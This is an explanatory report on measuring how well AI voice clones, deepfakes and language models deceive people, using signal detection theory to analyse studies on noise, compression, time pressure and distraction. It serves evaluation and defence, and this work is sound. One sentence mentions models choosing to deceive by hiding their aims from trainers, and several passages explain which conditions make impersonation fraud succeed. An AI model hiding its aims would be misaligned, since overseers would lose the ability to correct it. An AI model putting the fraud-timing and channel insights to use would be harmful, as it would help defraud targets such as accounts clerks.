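# Measuring how well AI can deceive people under realistic conditions

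## What a deception evaluation measures and what the laboratory leaves out

A deception evaluation tests how well an AI system, or a person using one, can make people believe something false. AI developers and academic researchers run these tests because speech synthesis and language models have made impersonation easy, and because developers must decide what to release and with which safeguards. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with volunteers. How well the results apply to real victims depends on the conditions under which the volunteers listened, watched or read.

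In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played genuine sentences and sentences in cloned voices, which are synthetic imitations of particular people, to thirty young adults in a dim, soundproof room. The listeners wore earphones, were paid, and after each sentence answered whether a real person or an AI had spoken it. They did this 297 times in about 25 minutes. Outside the laboratory, an accounts clerk might hear one of these cloned voices over a crackling line just before five on a Friday. The caller sounds like the finance director and wants a payment to go out today. The clerk has two other jobs to finish and no reason to think about synthetic speech.

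The clerk is invented, but US prosecutors allege similar crimes. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that they have charged three people over a scheme to steal about $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and attorneys. Prosecutors say the network used AI-generated voices and faces to trick employees into transferring the money, according to Edelson's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026).

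### Terms

The target is the person whom an AI system, or someone using it, tries to deceive or persuade. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, honest or not. Harmful manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of harmful manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) nests the terms this way. A chatbot that talks someone into a vaccination by citing accurate trial results has persuaded without manipulating. If it invents a shortage to hurry the person along, it has deceived them. If it plays on their fear of looking foolish but says nothing false, it has manipulated them without deceiving them.

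A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, and developers use the result to make decisions about release and safeguards. Much of the literature on AI deception is instead about whether a model chooses to deceive, for instance by hiding its aims from the people who train it. A model's tendency to deceive does not necessarily indicate how well it can influence people. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A voice-cloning program makes no choices about honesty, but it may still be useful for fraud.

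A raw success rate needs a baseline, because fraudsters were already deceiving people by telephone before voice models existed. Uplift is how much more a deceiver achieves with the AI than with the means already available. If a competent human mimic would have persuaded a clerk to make the same payment, the model's success with that clerk adds little to the danger.

### Success depends on the target and the conditions as well as the model

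People ask how deceptive a model is much as they ask how fast a car is. In that form the question has no answer, because whether a deception comes off depends also on who is at the other end and how the message arrives. The quantity that an evaluator estimates is

P(success | model, target, conditions),

which reads: the probability that the deception succeeds, given this model, this target and these conditions. The conditions include the quality of the sound, the time available, whatever else the target is doing, and whether anyone has warned the target. They also include prevalence, the share of items or contacts that are in fact deceptive. Each condition that the evaluator must set, whether by decision or by default, is a realism parameter. Laboratory conditions are one familiar group of settings: clean media, ample time, a single task, and usually participants who know what the researchers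 are testing. Degraded conditions leave the target less information, time or attention than that.

Even a modest change of setting can change the results considerably. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same forty recordings of human speakers to two groups of fifty people and gave both groups the same task. One group heard the recordings mixed with generic synthetic voices and identified 81% of the human recordings as human. The other heard them mixed with voice clones, which are harder to tell from people, and identified only 62%. Lavan and colleagues suspect that hearing the clones made listeners second-guess themselves.

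In the same experiment, Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and silences from every recording, human and synthetic, so that obvious flaws would not give the answer away. This made the comparison of voices fair, but it also limited what the result means, because the recordings did not sound like phone calls.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting in which it was measured. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) raises this problem for software that detects deepfakes (synthetic or altered media that pass for genuine). A detector that scores well on curated clips may fail once a conferencing system has compressed the video. The same problem arises with human listeners, because a laboratory measures how likely a deception is to succeed under one set of conditions, while a claim about the world needs an average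 over the conditions that targets actually meet. Fraudsters can also influence that average by choosing when to call, such as just before the end of the working day on a Friday.

### Four outcomes that studies often mix

An evaluation also needs to define success. A target may fail to spot a fake, such as a synthetic voice, or believe a claim, such as that the finance director wants an invoice paid. The target may also adopt a more favorable attitude toward a policy or product, or act on a request to send money. Researchers have measured all four outcomes under the headings of deception and persuasion, but a result for one is poor evidence about the others.

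How convincing voice clones appear can depend on what listeners are asked. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people and recruited two groups of about 300 listeners. One group judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker, without knowing that AI was involved, and accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time. The other group judged whether single recordings were real or AI-generated and caught about 60% of the clones, so about 40% passed. The question about identity is surely the closer match for the clerk, who is at most wondering whether the speaker is the finance director.

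Spotting a synthetic voice is also different from spotting a fraud. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had 22 people classify 16 short recordings of the opening of a scam call as human or AI. Human speakers and a speech synthesiser had read the same four scripts, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. Every recording was a scam, including those that listeners correctly classified as human. The experiment was designed to study how people perceive voices, so its results don't measure how many people would have handed over their bank details.

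What people believe and what they do can differ in either direction. Bhatti and colleagues cite a finding by Tu and colleagues that people often comply with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. Conversely, Ho and colleagues describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that the recipient stopped by asking a question that drew on shared knowledge, so the quality of the voice hardly mattered. Ho and colleagues therefore want evaluators to describe the whole scenario: the channel, the participants' roles, the action requested, the point at which the recipient could complete it, and the point at which the scenario ends. They propose this for testing defences, where a warning that comes after the transfer is useless. It suits tests of a model's capability equally well, because the evaluator must specify what the deceiver was trying to get.

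Attitudes are the furthest from the clerk's case. A volunteer whose opinion moves a few points on a scale after talking to a chatbot may or may not vote, buy or pay differently, so a study that measures only opinions can't show whether the chatbot changed what people do.

### Sensitivity and criterion

When researchers measure whether people spot fakes, they need more than the share of fakes caught to interpret the result. A listener who calls every recording fake will catch all the fakes without showing any skill. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, therefore uses both the hit rate, which is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of genuine items that people call fake.

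Imagine that each recording gives the listener some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two ranges overlap. The listener draws a line somewhere and calls everything beyond it fake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages for fake and genuine recordings, so it describes how well the person can tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, or how much evidence the person needs before calling something fake. A higher c means fewer accusations. The formulas are

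d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

An invented example shows why the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both matter. Listeners in a quiet room hear 100 fake and 100 genuine recordings. They catch 80 of the fakes and wrongly accuse 20 of the genuine speakers. The researchers then change one condition, and the hit rate drops to 60%. That drop could have two quite different explanations.

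| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Loss of sensitivity | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% |
| Shift of criterion | 60% | 7.6% | 1.68 | 0.59 | 76% |

Both changes help a fraudster equally, since 40 fakes in 100 now get through instead of 20, but they matter differently to anyone trying to protect the listeners. After the shift of criterion, listeners can still hear the difference as well as before but are slower to accuse, so a warning might bring the hit rate back to 80%. After the loss of sensitivity, which leaves d′ at 0.51, a warning could restore that rate only if listeners also accused about 63% of genuine callers. Overall accuracy hides much of this, falling by only four points in the last row even though the number of missed fakes doubles.

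Real results look different once they go through the same formulas. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a survey in which 1,276 people classified images, audio and video, reports that participants were right about 38.8% of synthetic items and 64.6% of authentic ones. Treated as a hit rate and a false alarm rate (38.8% and 35.4%), those averages give a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about 0.33. The participants could barely tell the items apart, and they leaned towards calling things real. The averages that Barrington and colleagues found for single voices, 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices correctly labelled, come out at a d′ of roughly 0.7 with hardly any leaning. For voice clones Lavan and colleagues report a d′ of 0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero. (They count a human voice called human as a hit, so their c has the opposite sign; on the definition above it is 0.29, again a lean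 towards "human".)

The formulas also help to catch inconsistent results. Bhatti and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 37.5% and a d′ near zero, but with equal numbers of human and synthetic clips, a d′ of zero should mean 50% correct. The study had only 22 listeners, so it is probably best not to rely on either figure.

Yang and colleagues used the method to test whether training helps listeners detect cloned voices. Between two rounds of judgements, the listeners heard about twelve minutes of speech labelled "human" or "AI". For the most faithful clones, d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.34, which was not a statistically significant change, but the criterion shifted clearly. Yang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the listeners noticed that two-thirds of the recordings were synthetic and became more willing to answer "AI". If the researchers had counted only the clones that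 listeners caught, they could have mistaken this shift for an improved ability to tell clones from human speech.

### Which way the laboratory errs

The thesis that laboratory tests understate the danger of AI deception draws on research into deepfakes, phishing, social psychology and AI persuasion rather than on a single founding paper. The usual experiment gives the target a warning, a clear signal, plenty of time and nothing else to do. Real targets often lack all of these, so they should catch fewer fakes than the volunteers did. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, reached this conclusion about deepfake video after testing several such conditions. If they are right and the point carries over to other media, a developer could test a model on alert volunteers, find its success rate tolerable, release it with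 light safeguards, and then discover that it deceives clerks at work much more often.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* gives the thesis some indirect support. Its survey imitated a social media feed and avoided several common features of earlier experiments, such as instant feedback, unlimited time and telling participants what share of the items was synthetic. Overall accuracy was 51.2%, and accuracy for audio and video was lower than earlier studies had typically found. The researchers suspect that the more natural conditions explain the gap. That may be right, but the fakes also differed between studies, so comparing the results cannot establish whether accuracy was lower because the conditions were harder or because the fakes were more convincing.

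Laboratory tests may instead overstate the danger, because they also remove things that protect people. The survey behind *As Good as a Coin Toss* left out captions and other users' comments, and gave participants no way to check a source. The listeners in the experiment by Yang and colleagues had never met the speakers, whereas the clerk may have worked with the finance director for ten years. The clerk can also ring back, ask a colleague or insist on the usual form. Volunteers lose nothing by being wrong, and an experiment may require them to hear a whole message when a real target would have hung up. Some attacks fail even without a detector, so Ho and colleagues want every test of a defence to include a comparison group without it.

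Departures from laboratory conditions may make deception easier or harder to detect. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that prior information and audio quality can affect how well people detect synthetic speech, and that changing the modality, such as by adding pictures to sound, can help or hurt detection depending on the cues available.

The thesis and its rival can both be true because they can apply to different outcomes. Listeners can barely tell the best voice clones from real voices even in clean recordings, so a bad phone line can't reduce their sensitivity much further. But whether targets become suspicious, and what they can do about it if they do, can still vary. A clerk whose firm requires a call-back before every large payment may be safer than the laboratory figures indicate, while a clerk who can send the money alone may be much less safe.

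## Poor sound and picture

Phone networks and video services deliver only part of what a microphone or camera picks up. The loss may remove the flaws by which people recognise synthetic media, and it can make genuine recordings sound or look similarly flawed. Both effects make fakes harder to tell from the real thing. How much this helps a deceiver depends on how well people could tell the difference to begin with.

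### How a channel removes cues

Speech contains sound from below 100 hertz (vibrations per second) to above 8,000. Older phone lines carry only the band from 300 to 3,400 hertz, and 4G and 5G calls carry 50 to 7,000, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper that promotes a commercial detector. Older lines therefore remove most of the hiss in an "s" or an "f". *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) cites earlier work that found the most telling signs of synthetic speech in the high frequencies. On an older line, a listener hears little of a clone's faulty hiss or a real speaker's natural one, so the two voices sound more alike.

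The remaining sound goes through a codec, a program that compresses speech for transmission and rebuilds it on arrival. At high bitrates, the rebuilt sound closely matches the original. At the lowest bitrates, a mobile codec sends little more than a description of the speaker's vocal tract and the buzz or hiss passing through it, and the receiving phone generates a voice from that description. On a poor mobile connection, the clerk therefore hears a generated voice even when the caller is the real finance director.

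Internet calls send sound in packets. When packets arrive late or not at all, the software repeats, stretches or skips fragments of speech, which can make the voice stutter or sound metallic. A listener trying to detect a machine can easily take these faults as signs of one. Background noise covers the quieter parts of the voice, such as breaths and the ends of words, without changing the voice itself. Background speech also distracts the listener.

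Video compression discards fine detail and small changes from one frame to the next, because viewers rarely miss them. But such details, like a soft edge along the jaw or a flicker in the skin, often give away a face swap, in which software lays one person's face over another's. Strong compression removes these signs and also adds blur and jagged edges to real faces.

Automatic detectors give a rough idea of how much evidence of fakery survives, since researchers can run the same recordings through many channels. Their performance is usually measured by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. For one detector, tested on deepfakes from public sources, *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a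 rate of 8.3% on the original files. The rate was 8.0% after compression to 48 kilobits per second, 10.9% at 24 and 25.1% at 12, so describing audio as "compressed" is of little use without the bitrate.

Narrower bandwidth also makes detection harder. In *SONAR* (2025), the detector's equal error rate rose from about 6% to about 50% as the sampling rate fell from 16 to 4 kilohertz. The lowest setting removes everything above 2,000 hertz, which is more than any ordinary phone line removes. *SONAR* also reports that retraining on speech with the same narrow bandwidth restores most of the accuracy, so narrowband speech still contains usable evidence, at least for software.

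Sukhdeve and colleagues looked for acoustic cues to fake speech that survive transmission. They built detectors on clean recordings, drawing on 36 acoustic measures, and tested them on recordings from seven channels, including mobile and landline telephony. The error rate of the detector that used all 36 measures varied by 13.1 percentage points across channels. The error rate of a detector that used only four measures of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, varied by 3.4 points. That resonance lies mostly between 200 and 1,200 hertz, so even an old phone line carries most of it. But across all the degraded recordings, the four-measure detector erred about as often as the full one (22.9% against 23.5%). For one of the six speech generators in the training data, the first formant averaged 660 hertz, against 666 in real speech, so this average would do little to distinguish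 that generator's fakes.

But researchers have to test people to find out how poor sound affects them, because detectors are a poor guide. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that compression which left recordings sounding good still impaired detectors badly, because they relied on traces that people can't hear and so can't miss. Listeners may instead go by pace, pauses and intonation, which a phone line affects much less. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) point out that their simulated phone line left timing unaltered and mostly preserved intonation.

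### Four viewing conditions for deepfake video

Josephs and colleagues did this for video. They used silent 12-second clips of single faces from a dataset released in 2019 for a deepfake detection contest. They excluded the crudest fakes and any they could not tell from the original. In the baseline condition, 180 people judged 100 clips each, half of them fake, with no time limit and with feedback after every answer.

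Four more groups of 180 did the same task with one thing changed. One group saw heavily compressed clips, at a setting of 40 on a scale where 18 looks lossless and 23 to 28 is acceptable. Another saw only two seconds of each clip. A third had to count the odd digits in a string that flashed up on the video, and for the fourth, only 20% of the clips were fake.

| Condition | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
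|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.3% | 28.1% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Heavy compression | 65.5% | 40% | about 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Counting task | 67.4% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 20% of clips fake | 54.8% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |

(For heavy compression the published table gives a d′ of 4.57. This is surely a misprint, since the hit and false alarm rates imply about 0.65. The same calculation gives 1.20 for the baseline, a little below the published average of individual scores, so the true value for compression is probably slightly above 0.65 as well.)

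All four changes lowered the hit rate significantly. Heavy compression and two-second clips produced nearly the same hit rate, 65.5% and 65.3%, but compression did more harm because it also raised false alarms. People who saw compressed clips called 40% of the genuine videos fake, while people who saw short clips made this mistake no more often than the baseline group. Compression hid flaws in the fakes and added flaws to the genuine faces, and sensitivity fell by roughly half. Short clips and the counting task each reduced sensitivity by about a fifth.

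Making fakes rare reduced hits by far the most, but it did not change sensitivity significantly. It raised the criterion, because people who seldom come across a fake want stronger evidence before judging a clip fake. Short clips also raised the criterion a little, while compression and counting had no significant effect on it.

Josephs and colleagues also checked how often the majority of viewers was right about a given video. The majority correctly judged 84% of videos in the baseline condition, 80% to 82% with short clips, a counting task or rare fakes, and 72% with heavy compression. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense because rushed or distracted viewers miss different things, so a majority makes up for individual lapses, whereas compression removes the same detail for everyone.

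The hit rates describe fakes from 2019 and are no guide to current video. Josephs and colleagues therefore emphasize the changes between conditions, but those may not apply to today's fakes either. The study excluded every fake that already passed as genuine, so each remaining fake had a flaw that a poor picture could hide.

The experiment also tested each condition singly, and a real target may face all of them at once. Josephs and colleagues suspect that the effects can stack. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c gives a feel for what that would mean:

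z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c

If d′ were 0.65 under heavy compression and c were 0.48 when fakes are rare, and neither condition changed the other's effect, people would catch about 44% of the fakes, fewer than under either condition alone. But the joint effect is unknown, and the two conditions might well interact. Someone who watches many blurry videos, nearly all of them genuine, could learn to ignore blur, and might then accuse fewer genuine faces without missing many more fakes.

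### Restaurant noise, mobile calls and dropped packets

For speech, the closest counterpart is an older experiment by Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*. Earlier work cited in the paper had found that people were worse at spotting synthetic speech when it lost its upper frequencies. The researchers asked listeners to imagine guarding a bank against fake voices and to rate how human each of 32 recordings sounded. Each recording was either genuine speech or the output of one of three synthesisers from a 2019 research challenge. Listeners heard the recordings clean, over the noise of a crowded restaurant, through a simulated mobile connection at 4.75 kilobits per second, and through a Zoom call in which the researchers dropped most of the incoming data. The 165 people in the analysis were right 56% of the time overall.

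In clean audio, listeners took the two weaker synthesisers for human about 20% of the time, and genuine speech about 80% of the time. In restaurant noise, those rates rose to about 45% and 90%. These rough figures give a d′ of 1.7 in clean audio and 1.4 in noise, while c rises from zero to about 0.6. So the noise mostly made listeners more willing to call any voice human, and to a smaller extent made it harder for them to tell synthetic speech from genuine speech.

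The mobile connection seems to have done more damage to sensitivity itself. It made the weaker synthesisers sound more human, about as much as noise did, but it made genuine speech sound less human, and listeners disagreed widely about the genuine speech. The dropped data on the Zoom call instead made every kind of voice sound less human, and even genuine speech had a median below 50%. Terblanche and colleagues suggest that people expect such distortion from a machine when they are listening for one. A clerk who isn't listening for one might just blame the connection. The Zoom condition was also extreme, since the researchers chose passages with obvious damage.

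Results also varied with age. Adults under 35 did worst on the mobile recordings and best on the internet call, while those over 50 did best on the mobile recordings. A test that recruits mostly young volunteers could therefore give a wrong estimate of how a phone line affects the people fraudsters actually call.

These voices are now outdated, but one result is still relevant. The best of the three synthesisers sounded at least as human as genuine speech in every condition, including clean audio, so it didn't need a bad line to sound human.

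### Video shot on a phone

Poor picture quality doesn't always make people worse at spotting deepfakes. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people and 95 automatic detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. One set was a standard benchmark of YouTube footage, with faces mostly turned to the camera. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home on phones while drinking from a mug or walking around the room, and the researchers then used a publicly available program to swap their faces. One hundred people rated each set, and each person rated 60 videos.

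| | Benchmark footage | Phone-shot footage |
|---|---|---|
| People, average accuracy | 0.743 | 0.784 |
| Detectors, average accuracy | 0.610 | 0.537 |

The home videos were darker and less sharp, and software could find a face in only 81% of their frames, compared with nearly all frames in the benchmark. The detectors' accuracy fell almost to chance. People stayed accurate, scoring slightly higher than they had on the benchmark.

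This is compatible with the result for heavy compression, because the loss of quality happens at a different stage. Compressing a finished fake hides flaws that are already there. When someone films on a phone, the quality is poor before the forgery begins, and the face-swapping software has to work with that footage. If the face turns away, disappears behind a mug or is in shadow, the swap may go wrong and leave the viewer more to notice. Poor footage may therefore hinder the forger as well as the viewer. Postiglione and colleagues describe no further compression of the finished fakes.

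That explanation is plausible but untested. The two sets also differed in the methods that produced the fakes, in what the videos showed, and in who rated them, so the rise from 0.743 to 0.784 can't be attributed to filming on a phone. To separate the causes, researchers would have to film the same scenes well and badly, forge both versions, and show each with and without compression. An informal counterexample comes from a US judge who asked Postiglione and colleagues to fake a video of him chopping wood. The video was filmed outdoors with a moving camera, and the face was often small or partly hidden. The resulting fakes were hard for both people and detectors to recognise.

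Comparing videos within each set gives some idea of what people rely on. In the benchmark, human accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest. A general score for picture quality predicted how well detectors did there, but it did not predict how well people did in either set. People's pooled verdict was confidently wrong in 27 cases, and in 22 of them they had taken a fake for real. The detectors' pooled verdict was confidently wrong about eight videos, all of them genuine. Postiglione and colleagues suspect that detectors mistake traces of compression, which genuine videos also have, for signs of forgery. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* reports that speech detectors trained on fakes with codec traces tend to associate those traces with fakery, so they may flag genuine recordings that have passed through a codec.

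### When clean fakes already pass

Listeners in the experiment by Lavan and colleagues had almost no ability to tell voice clones from real voices even in clean audio, so a poor channel could have made them only slightly worse. In a follow-up, 50 new listeners heard real voices, clones and generic synthetic voices together, and called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human. With the d′ of 0.10 and the c of 0.29 from the original experiment, the formulas give a hit rate of about 40%. If a phone line then removed every remaining cue and the criterion didn't change, the hit rate would be 39%. The same total loss would have taken viewers in the baseline condition of Josephs and colleagues from about 74% to 50%.

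Detection of those clones was already as low as it could go in a quiet room. Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether this is true of current voices in general, and the results depend on the voice and on the question asked.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected judgements from 1,768 people on 138 speech generators, using an online game that let players replay each clip and told them the right answer afterwards. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes and accepted 64.1% of the genuine recordings, which works out at a d′ of about 0.9. Fakes from commercial systems were the hardest to detect, with 61.3% caught and a d′ of about 0.65. That is still well above chance (a d′ of zero), so a poor connection could make these listeners less accurate.

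Müller and Choong also compare their results with a similar game from 2021, which bears on how much ability to detect fakes listeners have left to lose. The share of fakes caught has barely changed since then (it was 72.9%), while acceptance of genuine speech has fallen from 72.7%. Listeners therefore told the two apart less well than in 2021, with d′ falling from about 1.2 to 0.9. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people hear the faults of synthetic speech as well as before and have only become more sceptical, but in that case listeners would have caught about 80% of fakes at the new rate of false alarms. The recordings also changed between the two studies, so the fall in d′ may reflect better fakes as much as any change in the listeners.

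Poor sound has less accuracy to take away when listeners judge who is speaking, because they already struggle to tell a clone from the real person. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. They said yes for 59% of pairs that matched a real recording with a clone of the same person, 69% of pairs of genuine recordings of one person, and 26% of pairs from two different real people. If "different speakers" counts as an accusation, the d′ between clones and genuine recordings is only about 0.27. The clones passed less often than the 80% that Barrington and colleagues found, but this is hardly reassuring, since listeners also rejected the real speaker in almost a third of cases. Listeners had not recognised the voice in 78% of the judgements. A clerk who knows the finance director's voice may do better, and would then have more accuracy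 to lose on a bad line.

None of these experiments simulated a phone line, and neither did Bhatti and colleagues, although their clips imitated scam calls. Girard and colleagues did simulate one, using the older 300-to-3,400-hertz band and a standard landline codec. Actors improvised customer-service calls, and six commercial systems then spoke the same words. Ninety-nine listeners heard the customer's previous remark, followed by the actor's reply and a system's version of it, and chose which reply sounded more like a real person. They picked the synthetic voice in only 19% of trials.

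Picking the synthetic voice out of a pair is easier than judging one voice alone. The standard correction for this multiplies z(81%) by the square root of two, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. Lavan and colleagues found 1.3 for generic synthetic voices in clean audio, but the similarity proves little because the voices, speakers and tasks all differed. Still, a narrow phone line clearly did not reduce these listeners to guessing. The systems had generated each line without access to the rest of the conversation, whereas the actors had been reacting to a customer, and a phone line preserves that sort of difference in delivery. The experiment used stock voices, however, so it can't show how convincing clones of real people would have been. Sounding less human also didn't put everyone off, since another group of listeners, who chose which agent they would rather talk to, picked the synthetic one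 36% of the time.

Longer exchanges seem to give people more evidence for judging whether a speaker is human. When people judged entire spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026), they took conversational AI systems for human well under half the time, and in the worst case only 7% of the time, while the rate for human dialogues in English reached 87%. A fraudster who has a system hold a live conversation therefore runs a greater risk of being detected than one who plays a single cloned sentence. A bad line might reduce that risk by letting the caller blame the connection for a late answer or a missed question, but none of these experiments captures that effect.

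Noise may even favour the clone. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which 80 British listeners heard speech in noise and understood clones of ten speakers better than they understood the speakers themselves. The experiment did not test whether listeners believed the voices were real, but a target who strains to follow the real finance director and understands the clone easily may well find the clone more convincing.

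Settling the size of the effect would require playing the same current clones, and genuine recordings of the same speakers, to similar listeners both clean and by phone. Girard and colleagues used a phone line but had no current clones and no clean condition. Lavan and colleagues played their clones only in clean audio. Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*, note a similar gap in related research on identifying which program produced a fake, where narrow-band telephone speech has received little attention.

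Until such results are in, the floor argument suggests that a phone line should barely reduce sensitivity when listeners who don't know the speaker hear a short sentence from a good clone. Poor sound or picture could reduce it more for weaker clones, for people who know the speaker well, and for fake video that viewers can still detect. Even at the floor, a channel can change how often a deception works by shifting the criterion, meaning how readily people judge something real. If restaurant noise makes people as willing to judge current voices real as it did in 2021, a fraudster could gain by playing some behind a clone that was already impossible to detect.

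## Time pressure and divided attention

People often take calls and read messages in a hurry or while doing something else, and fraudsters encourage the hurry. In the larger experiments, a deadline or a competing task made people somewhat worse at telling true from false, reducing their sensitivity by roughly a fifth. But participants couldn't check anything, and checking is probably the defence that haste damages most. Distraction can also make a target harder to persuade.

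### Three kinds of pressure

Experiments on "time pressure" or "cognitive load" may involve a short look at the material, a deadline for the decision, a second task that competes for attention, or a mixture of these. Each should affect the target differently. A clerk who receives a payment request can call the finance director back to check it, and can judge whether the request makes sense. The clerk may also remember a relevant fact, such as that the director is on holiday.

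Brief exposure to a message limits the evidence a person can use to judge it. If the clerk hears a request in a ten-second voicemail that can't be replayed, they may miss an odd phrase. They can still take as long as they need to think about the message afterwards, and they can ring back. Their judgement may be sensible but rest on too little evidence, or on a faulty memory of what the caller said.

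A deadline can limit what the clerk does with the evidence, even when all of it is in view. It should reduce checking first, because a call-back takes minutes, whereas remembering that the director is on holiday takes a moment. Only a very tight deadline should do much harm to recall and judgement.

A clerk who is given a second task still has the message and the time to check it. The clerk could stop typing and pick up the phone, but may not think to do so. The second task should therefore harm recall most, especially recall of rules that nothing in the message brings to mind, and people may fail to use checks that are still available.

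Most of the experiments give participants no way to verify what they are told, so they measure only the effects on recall and judgement. A ten-minute deadline may do more harm to a clerk whose best defence is a phone call than a deadline of a few seconds does to these participants.

### Deadlines and brief views of the news

Much of the evidence on time pressure comes from studies of news headlines. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed 760 Americans 32 headlines in the form of Facebook posts, half of them false, and asked whether each was accurate. One group had no time limit. The other had six seconds per headline, with a countdown on the screen, and lost any bonus for a headline if they ran over. People in a pilot without a limit took a median of 6.9 seconds, so the deadline hurried most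 participants, but only a little.

Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%. Nearly all of the change was in sensitivity, with d′ falling by a little under a fifth, from 1.44 to 1.17, while the criterion did not clearly move. Josephs and colleagues found a similar loss when they cut deepfake clips to two seconds. For an average participant and an unfamiliar headline, the estimates imply that the share of false headlines accepted as true rose by roughly a third, from about 13% to about 18%.

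Participants were much more likely to believe familiar headlines. The deadline slightly weakened this tendency, though one might expect people in a hurry to rely more on familiarity.

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) had already tested a harsher combination of time pressure and divided attention. In its main experiment, which recruited about 1,000 people, some participants had to remember a pattern of five dots while they judged a political headline within seven seconds, the average reading time in a pre-test. They then judged the same headline again with no time limit and no dots to remember. The second time, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The published coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third.

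Seeing a headline twice might have made people more careful, so Bago and colleagues also had a second group answer only once, with no time limit. This group accepted fewer false headlines than the hurried participants did in their first answers. The hurried participants also rejected more true headlines that didn't suit their politics. The experiment can't separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of memorizing the dots.

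Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, limited how long participants could view a news item but not how long they could take to judge it. For two weeks, 110 students at a German university received three phone notifications a day, each leading to a newly published news item. A language model had rewritten some of the items to make them false. On randomly selected occasions, the item disappeared after seven seconds and the questions followed; otherwise, it stayed on the screen beside the questions.

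The students rated how likely each item was to be correct, on a scale from 1 to 5. When they could look at the items for as long as they liked, they rated false ones 1.09 points below true ones. After a seven-second look, the gap was about 0.82, mainly because the false items seemed more credible. Each item had a heading and up to three sentences, and adults typically read about 240 words a minute, or about 28 words in seven seconds. Many students probably hadn't finished reading, and all of them had to answer from memory.

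After each answer, the students learned whether the item was false and could open the original story. Few did, but when the item was false, the odds of their opening the story were about 1.6 times as high after a short look as after an unlimited one. Shevchenko and colleagues suggest that the students wanted to read properly what they had only glimpsed. If so, some people who lack time will check later when checking is easy, but this helps only if they haven't already acted on the false information, for example by sending money.

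This experiment was closer to daily life than the other two, since the students read on their own phones wherever they were. They still knew that some of the news was false, because they were told so several times a week.

Time pressure should impair judgements of phishing emails more than judgements of headlines, because a careful reader can inspect an email's sender address and link, while a headline offers little to check beyond its claim. These experiments gave participants nothing similar to inspect, so their effect sizes probably underestimate the effect for email.

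### Believing under load

Bago and colleagues found that time pressure mostly increased belief in false headlines, while Sultan and colleagues found that it led to mistakes in both directions. An older theory in psychology, based on Spinoza's account of belief, predicts the first pattern. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already includes believing it and that rejecting it takes a further step, whereas Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza's further step takes effort, busy people will believe too many false claims but won't reject too many true ones. In signal detection terms, their criterion for calling a claim false will rise.

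In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) showed people true and false statements and sometimes interrupted them while they were learning whether a statement was true. Interruptions made people more likely to mistake false statements for true ones, but not true statements for false ones.

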